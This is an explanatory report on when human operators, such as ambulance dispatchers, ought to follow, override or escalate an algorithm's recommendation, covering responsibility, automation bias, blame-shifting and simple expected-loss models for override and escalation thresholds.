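# When an algorithm recommends what the operator knows is wrong: responsibility, override and escalation

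## The conflict, the people involved and the terms

Many organisations use software that proposes what a worker should do next, such as which road to take, which drug to give, how many nurses to put on a shift, or whether to climb or descend. The software may run on fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model. This report calls the software the recommender, and the person who must act on its proposal or refuse it the operator. Most proposals cause no trouble, but a conflict arises when the operator has local knowledge, meaning facts the recommender lacks, that counts against the proposal. Someone then has to decide whether the operator may depart from the proposal, whether the operator must ask first, and who is responsible for the outcome.

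In an invented case, a dispatch system recommends that an ambulance take its patient to hospital A, nine minutes away. The dispatcher has just heard by radio that A has shut its emergency entrance, but the system still lists A as open. Hospital B is fourteen minutes away.

The dispatcher can follow the recommendation, override it or escalate. To override is to act differently from what the recommender proposes. To escalate is to pass the conflict to another person who has the authority or the information to settle it. Employers can regulate both in two ways. One is permission before action, where the operator may not override until someone else approves. The other is notice after action, where the operator overrides at once and reports it afterwards.

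Ambulance services differ on whether crews may override a recommended hospital. *Developing and integrating a destination decision support algorithm* (Davies, 2025) describes a planned tool in Rwanda that will match injured patients to hospitals. The crew or the dispatch centre will either approve its choice or enter another hospital and a reason on a short form, without needing approval from anyone more senior. In New York City, under the fire department's directive *Transportation of Patients to Nearest Appropriate Ambulance Destination* (FDNY, 2025), crews "shall not override the CAD-recommended hospital" (CAD is the computer-aided dispatch system). The few exceptions need a doctor's approval.

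### Closed, dangerous or merely worse

The case as told concerns an unavailable option, meaning that nobody can carry out the recommendation, because the ambulance cannot get its patient through the door. A supervisor could hardly refuse the dispatcher permission to override it, and asking would delay the patient's care. The dispatcher may be mistaken about the door, though, because the radio message may be an hour old or may concern the visitors' entrance. A sensible rule for unavailable options therefore requires someone to check the facts but does not require permission. Sacramento County EMS Agency's *Hospital Status Change* (2025), a policy for emergency medical services in California, includes such a check, in which medics verify the hospital's status as they leave the scene.

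Suppose instead that A's doors are open but its CT scanner has failed. The ambulance can deliver the patient, but the patient may then not get an urgent diagnosis. That makes A an unsafe option, meaning one that the operator can carry out but that would expose someone to serious harm. How unsafe it is depends on the patient, and two Californian agencies have different rules. Under San Francisco EMS Agency's *Diversion Policy* (2026), a hospital without a working scanner must declare an "internal disaster", which closes it to all emergency ambulances except those carrying burns patients. Sacramento still sends a patient who is receiving CPR or has an unsecured airway to the nearest hospital, even if its scanner has failed. Sacramento's rule looks better for that patient, though San Francisco's is easier to apply from a screen.

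An operator who sees danger should probably be free to refuse first and discuss it later. In the invented case, a mistaken refusal would lose five minutes, while mistaken obedience could do much more harm, though how much would have to be calculated. After refusing A, someone must still choose where the patient goes, and a dispatcher may lack the medical knowledge to do so. In San Francisco, a physician at a designated base hospital makes the final decision on the destination.

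Now suppose A is open and working. The dispatcher thinks B is better, perhaps because A is crowded or because the patient's own doctors work at B, but knows no fact that rules A out. This is a disagreement of judgement, and the operator has a weaker case for overriding the recommendation. The recommender may use data from every hospital in the city, while the dispatcher relies on experience and a hunch. Requiring the dispatcher to get permission before acting is at least defensible here, especially if the patient is stable and there is time to ask.

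Even so, officials disagree about how much choice to leave ambulance crews. Indiana Public Media's *End of mandatory diversion gives ambulance crews flexibility* (2026) reports that since 1 September 2026 a crowded hospital in Indiana can only issue an advisory, and crews may still take a patient there. Eric Yazel of the state health department gave the example of a cancer patient on chemotherapy whose treatment team and records are at one hospital. Under the old system, an ambulance might have taken that patient elsewhere. Flooding or the loss of critical equipment can still close a hospital. FDNY, by contrast, does not let crews choose a hospital because it has a patient's earlier records. If a patient has a high-risk pregnancy or a complication after surgery, the crew must consult a physician before choosing a hospital that is not on the list. The previous directive required the nearest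 hospital only in severe or life-threatening emergencies, according to Fox 5 NY's *FDNY orders ambulances to take patients to closest hospital, sparking backlash*.

FDNY wrote its ban on overrides with patients' preferences in mind, and the directive has no clause for a crew that learns of a closure before the computer's list reflects it. Because the ban is flat, crews depend on that list being accurate. The city does adjust it. A witness told the City Council that an overloaded hospital temporarily drops out of the computer's suggestions, and he reserved the term "true diversions" for events like electrical failure and flooding (citymeetings.nyc, 2024).

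The operator must judge in a hurry which of these types a conflict belongs to, and is somewhat tempted to describe a preference as a danger. Hospitals face the same temptation, and San Francisco forbids them to declare an internal disaster merely because they are short of staff or beds.

### Why the recommender lacks the fact

The data are often stale. In the Rwandan plan, hospital staff will enter the state of their beds, staff, equipment and blood supplies "at least twice daily", so an entry could easily be half a day old when an ambulance relies on it. Sacramento County EMS Agency wants closed hospitals to update their status at least every two hours. San Francisco EMS Agency counts a hospital as open unless the status screen shows otherwise, so a closed hospital appears open until someone enters the closure.

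The operator is not always the first to learn of a change, either. *When patients don't know a hospital closed* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes emergency call records from Cleveland in which dispatchers sometimes did not know that a hospital had closed its emergency department. Data can also stay out of date after someone has reported a change. Fortune (2023) covered a lawsuit over the death of a driver who went off a collapsed bridge in North Carolina. The suit alleges that several people had told Google Maps about the collapse, including a resident who reported it in September 2020. The filing includes an email from that November in which Google confirmed receipt. If these allegations are true, the developer, the organisation that builds the recommender, had been told about the collapse by then, but the driver did not know about it.

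Some facts never enter a record. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight, mentions "undocumented hardship". A system that assesses welfare claims from papers cannot take account of hardship that left none. Ambulance crews also leave facts unrecorded, because their hands are full. *A Novel Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Digital Network for Prehospital Emergency Support*, on a system that selects the receiving hospital, describes real-time data entry at a rescue scene as "almost impossible". The system's developers turned to voice and image recognition instead.

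A fact can also be on file without being among the inputs the recommender uses. Sometimes this is deliberate. In the child-protection experiment behind *Better Together?* (2025), the agency gave the algorithm only case history and left current concerns to its workers, partly to remind them that their own diligence mattered. The paper suggests that this may have helped the workers and the algorithm complement each other. So a gap in the inputs need not be a defect, provided that operators know where it is and have the authority to act on the information the system lacks. A dispatcher who knows that the system has no field for entrances is better placed than one who assumes it has already taken the entrance into account.

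Better data will not help when the recommender's objective leaves out something that matters. For example, a dispatch system that minimises driving time may have the up-to-date address of a chemotherapy patient's usual hospital without it affecting the recommendation. Someone would have to change what the software optimises or let operators correct for the omission. Such gaps tend to appear as disagreements of judgement, because the operator has no hard fact to cite and can only say that the software is optimising for something slightly different from what is needed.

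### Who knows what, and who can change it

Besides the developer and the operator, the conflict involves a deployer, which is the organisation that puts the recommender to use and employs or directs the operator. It usually also involves a supervisor, and always a person whom the decision affects. For the invented case, their positions look roughly like this:

| Party | In the ambulance case | Can know | Can change |
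|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The firm that built the dispatch system | Which inputs the system uses, what it optimises, where it has failed before | Inputs, objective, warnings, the override control |
| Deployer | The ambulance service | Local conditions, complaints, patterns across many overrides | Rules, training, staffing, whether to use the system |
| Supervisor | The shift manager or on-call doctor | What other crews and hospitals have reported that day | The decision at hand, if someone reaches them in time |
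| Operator | The dispatcher | That A has shut its entrance | The destination, as far as the rules allow |
| Person affected | The patient | Their own history and wishes | Very little, beyond refusing |

The dispatcher knows the entrance is closed but cannot alter the software. The developer, who could add a field for closed entrances, will learn of this closure last, if ever. The deployer sits between them, and its rules largely determine whether the dispatcher's knowledge has any effect.

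A deployer can also give operators formal authority to override an algorithm but keep them from using it. EDPS gives the example of Poland's employment service, which used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers could formally override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. EDPS adds that operators also fear overriding a recommendation because they may later learn it was correct.

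Patients in New York who have full capacity to decide can decline the recommended hospital. The crew then records the refusal and leaves if it has little suspicion of serious illness, but must call a doctor for a decision if its suspicion is high.

### Senses of responsibility

Suppose the dispatcher follows the recommendation. The ambulance crew finds A shut, the patient reaches B late, and the delay causes lasting damage. The question of who is responsible can be answered in several ways, which Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

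Causal responsibility means having been a cause of the outcome, and an outcome can have many causes. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The recommendation, the out-of-date entry for hospital A and the dispatcher's order all meet this test. An accident investigator wants to list all of them, but the list is not yet enough to identify a culprit.

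Professional responsibility concerns the duties of a job. It falls under what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility, which covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a role. A dispatcher who neglects them may face retraining or dismissal even if the case never reaches court. The duties can also be unfair. By the paper's criteria, a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a service orders its dispatchers always to follow the list and also to bring every patient to a hospital that can treat them, those duties conflict whenever the list is wrong.

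Moral responsibility has stricter conditions. The person must have been a cause, must have had a practical choice, and must have known or been reasonably able to foresee what would result. If so, others may ask the person for reasons. Blame also requires that the person failed to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The dispatcher who heard the radio message and ignored it could be blamed, but one who never heard it could not, unless they should have been listening. A dispatcher whose employer threatens dismissal for any override has less of a choice.

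Legal responsibility, or liability, means being open to punishment or a claim for compensation. Negligence is the most common basis for compensation claims in common-law countries. To prove it, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. The duties of developers and deployers vary between legal systems.

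Either blame or liability can exist without the other. A dispatcher who ignores the radio may deserve blame but face no claim for damages because the crew noticed in time and the patient was unharmed. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay for a dispatcher's negligence even though its managers did nothing wrong. *What's my role?* (2024), on responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that such responsibility can fall on someone who made no causal contribution, whereas Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability. The two positions are consistent if the causal condition applies to the employee's wrong, for which the employer is then liable.

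Software can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot be blamed or held liable, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise. Blame and liability therefore have to rest with people and institutions. Critics worry that too much of both falls on the nearest operator, and have coined the terms "liability sink" for an operator who absorbs the legal claims and "moral crumple zone" for one who absorbs the blame.

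### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The term covers two kinds of error: users overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it, or they act on advice that is wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, describes people who miss errors even when they have access to information that would reveal them.

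The European Union's AI Act defines automation bias more loosely, as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). This definition doesn't mention contrary information. The Act requires providers, its word for developers, to enable the people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of that tendency.

The narrower definition is more useful for conflicts between a recommendation and local knowledge, because three dispatchers could send the ambulance to hospital A for different reasons. The first never heard the radio message. The second heard and believed it, but obeyed a rule against overriding. The third heard it but gave it too little weight because the screen still showed A as open. Only the third shows automation bias. A warning about bias might help that dispatcher, but it wouldn't help the first,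 or the second, who needs a different rule.

Operators can also trust an algorithm too little. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperforms the human alternative. A dispatcher whose system once recommended a closed hospital might reject good recommendations for months afterward.

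## Arguments about who should answer for the outcome

Arguments about blame mostly depend on two of the conditions for moral responsibility listed earlier, knowledge (the person could have foreseen the result) and control (the person could have acted otherwise). Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, use only these two when they ask who should answer for AI advice in medicine. They consider a doctor who uses a system whose errors are hard to detect. An operator with local knowledge is in a different position, so some of the best-known arguments need adjusting.

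Foreseeability is a fairly low bar, since harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have expected it. The dispatcher who has heard that hospital A's entrance is shut easily meets it. In negligence cases, English courts generally hold everyone in a trade to a common standard, but they also take into account any relevant knowledge a defendant had beyond the ordinary, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. A dispatcher who knew about the closure could therefore hardly argue that most dispatchers would not have known. But knowledge comes in degrees. The dispatcher may have a confirmed report or only a rumour, and may know that the entrance is shut without knowing how long the patient can wait.

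An operator needs more than an override button to be in control. Smith and colleagues imagine a clinician who is formally free to ignore an AI system, but a national body has endorsed the system, the hospital has paid for it, the clinician's insurer expects its use and the patient has asked for it. Each of these makes refusal a little harder. Even an operator with full authority may lack the time, training or workable alternative needed to use it well.

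So knowledge strengthens the case for blaming an operator who complies, and a lack of real authority to refuse weakens it.

### Four versions of the ambulance case

If the dispatcher hears the radio message, is allowed to choose another hospital without asking anyone, and still sends the ambulance to A, both conditions hold and the dispatcher is to blame. Even Smith and colleagues, who mostly defend clinicians, think it fair to hold a clinician responsible for following a "glaringly dangerous" recommendation.

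It is less clear who shares the blame. Smith and colleagues argue that a developer shares it because the developer chose to deploy the system, could foresee harmful outputs, and could foresee that users would sometimes accept them unwittingly. The last step fails here, because this dispatcher knew. But the ambulance service may still have been careless in letting its hospital list go out of date, and that carelessness doesn't disappear because one dispatcher behaved worse. Blame is not a fixed quantity to divide up. (In court, a developer might argue that the operator's knowing choice was a superseding cause, which is a separate matter.)

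Smith and colleagues discuss a system that researchers designed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The system therefore treated asthma as a sign of low risk. It was never used, but if it had been, a busy clinician might have sent an asthmatic patient home. Smith and colleagues think the clinician and developer could then plausibly share responsibility, since the clinician should have known better and the developer should have caught the error. If the clinician had noticed the error and sent the patient home anyway, most of us would judge the clinician more harshly, though the developer's mistake would be the same.

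If the service disciplines any dispatcher who departs from the list, the dispatcher can still refuse to follow it, and how far the threat of discipline excuses compliance depends on what the patient stands to lose. Fear of an awkward conversation excuses very little if the patient may die, while a serious prospect of dismissal excuses more, particularly if the likely harm is a short delay. Pressure can also come from outside the employer. Three of the 20 health professionals in the interview study *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025) worried about the legal implications of not following an AI tool's recommendation.

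Even under pressure, the dispatcher can usually tell someone. If the dispatcher reports the closure and the supervisor still orders the ambulance to A, the supervisor should take most of the blame, because he or she knew about the closure and could have sent the ambulance elsewhere. A dispatcher who complies without reporting the closure has a weaker excuse, because the supervisor doesn't know about it. The managers who wrote the rule are also responsible, because they could have foreseen that the list would sometimes be wrong.

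In the third version, the dispatcher sends the patient to B, and A was in fact shut. If the patient dies on the longer drive, the dispatcher chose the route but did nothing wrong. The family and the service can still ask why, and the dispatcher can explain. The dispatcher must be judged on what they knew at the time, so one who ignored the list on a whim and turned out to be right about A was merely lucky.

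Finally, the dispatcher may override the recommendation and be wrong. In this case, the radio message was about the visitors' entrance, A was open, and the extra five minutes hurt the patient. The dispatcher's responsibility then depends on whether the false belief was reasonable and whether there was time to check it. Failing to call the hospital looks careless if the call would have taken twenty seconds, but overriding without checking may have been the best decision available if the channel was busy and the patient was deteriorating.

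### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a mistaken override of this kind at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A relief valve had jammed open, cooling water was draining away, and emergency pumps had started automatically. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

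Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects that the coverage left out the people who had designed that control room and the managers who had known for weeks about a clogging problem and kept the reactor running. She calls an operator in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but she argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, while an operator who had only limited control over the system takes the blame.

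The argument holds only partly if the operator knew the advice was wrong. The definition depends on limited control, and an operator who knows a great deal about a problem may still have little control over it. Elish says that the Three Mile Island operators knew the system was malfunctioning but lacked the information or authority to correct it. The dispatcher who complies under threat of dismissal fits her concept well, perhaps better than those operators did, because that dispatcher knew exactly what was wrong. The concept does not cover the dispatcher who complied freely. Blaming that person is accurate, and it becomes unfair only if the service then treats the matter as closed and leaves its list unchanged.

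Elish also shows that an operator can have formal authority but very little practical control. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They stalled the aircraft, and it crashed, killing all 228 people on board. By the end, the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the stall warning came back. An inquiry limited to whether the pilots had the authority to act would miss their lack of practical control.

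Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and relies on a few prominent accidents that she chose to illustrate the idea. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, the press blamed the computer for the overdoses. Experiments would be needed to measure how readily observers blame operators in general.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about legal claims in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. Usually, the software recommends a treatment, and the clinician either accepts it or substitutes their own decision. The clinician did not help build the system and often can't tell how it reached its advice, yet is legally accountable for the result. The clinician absorbs liability that developers and hospitals might otherwise share, as a heat sink draws heat out of a machine. Lawton, who leads on clinical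 AI at a hospital trust, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.

The argument that operators become liability sinks depends partly on the system's opacity, and that part is much weaker when the operator has local knowledge. A dispatcher doesn't need to understand how the software ranks hospitals to know that one of them is closed. Lawton and colleagues themselves say that clinicians should feel more comfortable accepting liability where they have "genuine understanding and agency". By that standard, an operator who knew the recommendation was wrong and was free to refuse it is not a liability sink.

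The other part of the argument is about whom claimants choose to sue. Lawton and colleagues explain that a patient who sues the developer in England must identify and prove a defect in the product, which is expensive, whereas a negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The employer will usually pay, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. An operator on record as having known of the danger is even easier to sue, however much others contributed to the harm. Smith and colleagues add that a lawsuit harms the clinician personally and professionally no matter who pays.

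Lawton and colleagues would rather change what the software shows, which could be the predicted effects of each treatment, with the choice left to clinician and patient. An ambulance system built this way would list the driving time to each hospital without recommending one. The dispatcher would have more room to use what they know, although the ambulance service could still order staff to choose the hospital with the shortest time.

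### Policies that rely on a person to catch the error

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a human to make or review the final decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents of this kind and argues that people cannot reliably provide the required oversight, so the policies give false assurance that a flawed system is safe to use. Green also argues that the policies let agency leaders and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff, who had little say in the system's design or adoption.

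In Green's main example, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man based solely on a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the technology had not failed. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

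Much of Green's evidence for the first failure concerns people who must judge the quality of a prediction, such as judges looking at a defendant's risk score. They tend to override good scores and keep bad ones. Noticing that a hospital has closed is much easier, so this evidence doesn't show that dispatchers are equally bad at it. But the research on automation bias does apply to dispatchers, and Green reports that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

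He also considers overrides meant to make up for something the algorithm leaves out. He recommends changing the algorithm to cover every relevant criterion, or no longer using it if that isn't feasible. This is good advice for a lasting omission, such as a dispatch system with no field for broken scanners. It seems too strict for facts that are only ten minutes old. No hospital list will ever be perfectly current, so some overrides by people with newer information are unavoidable, and a service that dropped its software for that reason might send more patients to the wrong place.

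The second failure, according to Green, is that even effective overseers would make it harder to hold leaders accountable for adopting a system. If dispatchers quietly correct the list every day, the service has little reason to fix it, and when a dispatcher misses a closure, the service can blame the dispatcher.

Green proposes replacing these policies with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. It would then publish the report and wait for public review and approval. An ambulance service would have to find out how often its hospital list is wrong, and whether dispatchers catch the errors under the rules it intends to impose. The service could not use such a review to predict a particular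 closure, and managers might use the approval to avoid blame. The main advantage of the proposal is that managers who have signed a report on how often the list is wrong can't later say they didn't know about the errors.

### Duties that stay with the operator

Many people hold that a professional remains responsible whatever the software recommends. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), a paper on AI in medical care, argues that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool. That seems right, since nobody can sensibly blame software, but it doesn't follow that developers and managers are blameless.

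Smith and colleagues reject a stronger version of this argument, which holds that the clinician in charge is responsible for missing an error or acting on bad advice because it is the clinician's job to weigh advice from colleagues and computers and spot the errors in it. They reply that this assumes the clinician can spot the error. When an opaque system supposedly outperforms doctors, the clinician will be at fault for following it when it is wrong and for ignoring it when it is right, but cannot tell when it is wrong.

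This reply works for the cases Smith and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't help an operator who has already spotted the error. The dispatcher has confirmed the closure, so is not in that dilemma, and may also be the last person able to prevent the harm, since the crew may learn of the closure only at the door. An operator who is the only one able to act in time has a strong reason to act, and the algorithm's recommendation is a poor excuse for not doing so.

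This argument still concerns who should act. Even if the dispatcher could have saved the patient, others may also have failed to do their jobs. A duty to act also requires some authority to do so. The American aviation rule that Elish quotes makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and also "the final authority" over its operation. An employer that holds operators responsible without giving them such authority would make them a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for people who are blamed for failures they had little control over.

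Berz argues that a doctor is not automatically negligent for declining to follow a system that outperforms the average physician. She thinks doctors have a duty to rely on such a system only if an institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its output in context. Berz wants clinicians to remain the legally accountable decision-makers, but her position also requires the people who design and approve a system to justify it before doctors must rely on it.

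### Does disagreement with a machine call for a third opinion?

Physicians who disagree with a colleague often consult another. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, extend this practice to diagnostic software. The physician makes a diagnosis, then compares it with the software's. The diagnosis stands if the two agree, and otherwise the physician consults another physician. Kempt and Nagel reason that a doctor who goes ahead against a dissenting opinion owes more of a justification than one whose opinion nobody has challenged.

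Kempt and Nagel warn that a physician might look at the machine's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it, avoiding the disagreement and the extra consultation the rule would then require. They suggest software that only responds to a diagnosis the physician has already made, together with an appeal to professional ethics. The software sounds more dependable than the appeal.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand object that the burden of proof is symmetrical, so a physician needs good reasons for agreeing with the machine just as much as for disagreeing. The ambulance case supports them. A dispatcher who missed the radio message will agree with the screen that A is open, but the agreement proves nothing because the dispatcher and the system are relying on the same outdated entry. A rule that requires checking only after a disagreement would not catch this error.

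How much weight a machine's disagreement deserves also depends on how good its opinion is, and clinicians differ on that. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), an interview study on melanoma detection, some compared the software's second opinion to one from a more expert colleague, and others to one from a peer or a less expert colleague. Public bodies can exploit the vagueness of the term "second opinion". Green notes that Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limitations.

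The case for a duty to consult is weak when the operator has decisive local knowledge. A colleague's dissent matters because the colleague has looked at the same evidence and reached another conclusion. The dispatch system has no record of the closure, so its continued recommendation of A is no evidence that A is open. A call to the hospital would settle the question better than a third opinion. Kempt and Nagel's rule makes more sense when the disagreement is one of judgement, because the machine's recommendation then carries some weight.

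## Models of when to follow, override or escalate

These arguments leave open how sure a dispatcher must be that hospital A is shut before sending the ambulance to B. A short calculation comparing the expected harm of each choice gives a rough answer. Economists and computer scientists have built more elaborate models on the same idea.

### How much doubt justifies an override

Let q be the probability that the recommended option is bad, as the operator judges it from everything they know, including the fact that the software recommended it. Let F be the loss from following bad advice and V the loss from overriding good advice. If following good advice and overriding bad advice cause no loss, the expected loss is qF from following and (1 − q)V from overriding. Overriding is better when qF is larger than (1 − q)V, which happens when q is larger than V/(F + V).

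Suppose that arriving at a shut hospital does the patient 100 units of harm and that five needless minutes on the road do 10. These values are illustrative, and only their ratio matters. The threshold is then 10/110, or about 0.09, so the dispatcher should choose B if the probability that A is shut is higher than that.

An operator who follows this rule will often override correct recommendations. If the dispatcher overrides ten times at q = 0.1, about nine of those overrides will be needless, for a total loss of 90, but following the recommendation all ten times would have led to a loss of about 100. An ambulance service that grades dispatchers on how many of their overrides proved correct would therefore penalize good decisions.

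In a disagreement of judgement, either mistake usually does little harm. If F and V are both 10, the threshold is 0.5, and the dispatcher should override only when the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. A danger to life makes F large, but this lowers the threshold only if the alternative is fairly harmless. If B is forty minutes away and the patient is unstable, V may be as large as F.

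### What blame does to the threshold

Suppose the service imposes a penalty P on dispatchers whose overrides prove needless, but none on those who follow bad recommendations. The dispatcher's loss from a wrong override becomes V + P, and the threshold rises to (V + P)/(F + V + P). With P = 90, the threshold is 100/200, or 0.5.

Overriding is still better for the patient whenever q is above 0.09. At q = 0.3, the patient's expected loss is 30 if the dispatcher follows the recommendation and 7 if the dispatcher overrides it, yet the dispatcher follows it. The dispatcher has weighed the contrary information correctly, though an observer might call the decision automation bias.

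Adding an equal penalty for following bad advice wouldn't fully correct this either. With 90 on each side, the threshold falls only to 100/290, or about 0.34, because the penalty is the same for a five-minute detour as for a shut hospital. The service could get back to 0.09 by keeping the penalties in proportion to the harm, which here means 900 for wrongly following, but reducing P is easier.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) derives the same threshold in a fuller model. A decision-maker sees an algorithm's recommendation and some private information, such as how a defendant answered questions in court. The decision-maker wants the same outcome as the algorithm's designer, but suffers an extra loss for any mistake that goes against the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra loss never reduces compliance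 and never improves outcomes. People can do better with no recommendation when the extra loss is very large and the algorithm has much less information than they do. They then follow the recommendation despite their better information.

Institutions may cause part of the extra loss. A doctor who departs from an algorithmic standard and harms a patient is likely to attract more scrutiny than one who followed it. McLaughlin and Spiess cite research in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail cases. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability in healthcare, also concludes that following the machine appears legally safer for the practitioner.

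The rest may be psychological. People may treat the recommendation as a reference point and weigh losses relative to it more heavily than gains. If losses count twice as much as gains, P equals V, and the ambulance threshold rises from 0.09 to 20/120, or about 0.17. To produce P = 90, losses would have to count ten times as much as gains, so a threshold as high as 0.5 probably requires penalties from an employer or a court.

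The penalty P may also be smaller for some overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess expect institutions to punish a risky choice made against cautious advice more than a cautious choice made against risky advice. A doctor who orders a needless test may annoy an insurer but will rarely face a lawsuit. An operator who refuses a dangerous recommendation is often making the cautious choice, so P could be small in some of the cases that matter most. But a dispatcher who sends a dying patient past the nearest hospital may still face a large penalty, because the detour will look reckless if it turns out to have been needless.

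An operator who is certain that A is shut expects no penalty for a wrong override, so no value of P will deter them. A fixed penalty, d, for every override, right or wrong, can. It changes the threshold to (V + d)/(F + V), as McLaughlin and Spiess show in an extension of their model. In the ambulance example, a d of 45 raises the threshold to 0.5, and at 100 or more the operator complies even when certain that the advice is bad. A service imposes such a penalty when it disciplines operators for every departure from the list and, on a smaller scale, when it requires a form or phone call for each override.

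*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a rational person who may accept an AI's advice despite being more accurate than the AI, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort of deciding independently. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. Making overrides easy seems safer than paying for them, because a bonus has to match the effort it offsets. If overriding took no effort, paying dispatchers the equivalent of 5 units for each override would lower their threshold for overriding to about 0.045, and they would override too often.

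These figures assume that the operator gives the patient's loss full weight. A dispatcher who gives it a tenth of that weight and faces P = 90 has a threshold of about 0.90. Pressure to comply can also help. McLaughlin and Spiess note that more compliance may improve decisions if the operator's priorities already differ from the designer's, as when a dispatcher prefers whichever hospital is nearest the depot.

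Senior operators may have more to lose than junior ones. Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, models an expert who cares about their reputation and recommends either a safe or a risky option. Under a condition on how informative success and failure are, experts with better reputations need stronger evidence before they recommend the risky option. The expert in the model gives advice rather than receiving it, so this is only an analogy, but it raises the possibility that the most knowledgeable dispatchers are also the slowest to override the algorithm.

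### When to ask first

Suppose the dispatcher can also ask a supervisor who is always right, and that waiting for the answer costs 4 units. Since five minutes cost 10 units, that is a two-minute wait. Escalating costs 4 whatever the value of q, while the expected losses from the other choices vary (P is zero here):

| Probability that A is shut | Follow | Override | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 9.8 | 4 |
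| 0.30 | 30 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.1 | 4 |

Escalating is better than following when 100q is more than 4, so when q is above 0.04. It is better than overriding when 10(1 − q) is more than 4, so when q is below 0.6. The dispatcher should therefore escalate when q is between 0.04 and 0.6. Above 0.6, waiting does more harm than the risk of a needless detour, and when the dispatcher is nearly certain, it adds almost nothing but delay. A rule that requires permission before overriding imposes that delay on every dispatcher who has confirmed a closure. Notifying the supervisor afterwards keeps the supervisor informed without delaying the patient's care.

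*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) reaches a compatible rule for language models that can either act or hand a decision to a person. The model should escalate when its confidence in its own decision is below 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error). For the dispatcher, escalating costs 4, and the rule gives the same two limits. Overriding, where an error costs 10, requires a confidence of 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Following, where an error costs 100, requires a confidence of 1 − 4/100, or 0.96, that A is open.

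If the service also penalises wrong overrides at P = 90, the upper limit rises from 0.6 to 0.96, and the dispatcher escalates almost every doubt. This is much better for the patient than silent compliance. At q = 0.3, a dispatcher who faces this penalty and has nobody to ask follows the algorithm, with an expected loss of 30, while one with a good supervisor asks, with a loss of 4. A fast and reliable supervisor can therefore undo much of the harm that blame causes. But the supervisor also receives many more calls, and if they queue up, everybody waits longer.

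The dispatcher could also ring hospital A. If a thirty-second call settles whether the entrance is open, the loss is 1 unit and calling is the best choice for any q between 0.01 and 0.9. Calling is better than waiting two minutes for the supervisor at every q. Asking the supervisor becomes more useful when the facts are clear but the choice isn't, for example when the dispatcher doesn't know how long the patient can go without a CT scan.

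### Fallible reviewers, long waits and false certainty

Real supervisors make mistakes, so suppose this one is wrong one time in ten, whether or not A is shut. The expected harm from escalating is then 4 for the wait, plus a tenth of the harm from each kind of mistake, weighted by the probability that A is shut or open. The range in which escalating is best shrinks from 0.04–0.6 to roughly 0.055–0.26. If the supervisor is wrong 28% of the time or more, escalating is never best.

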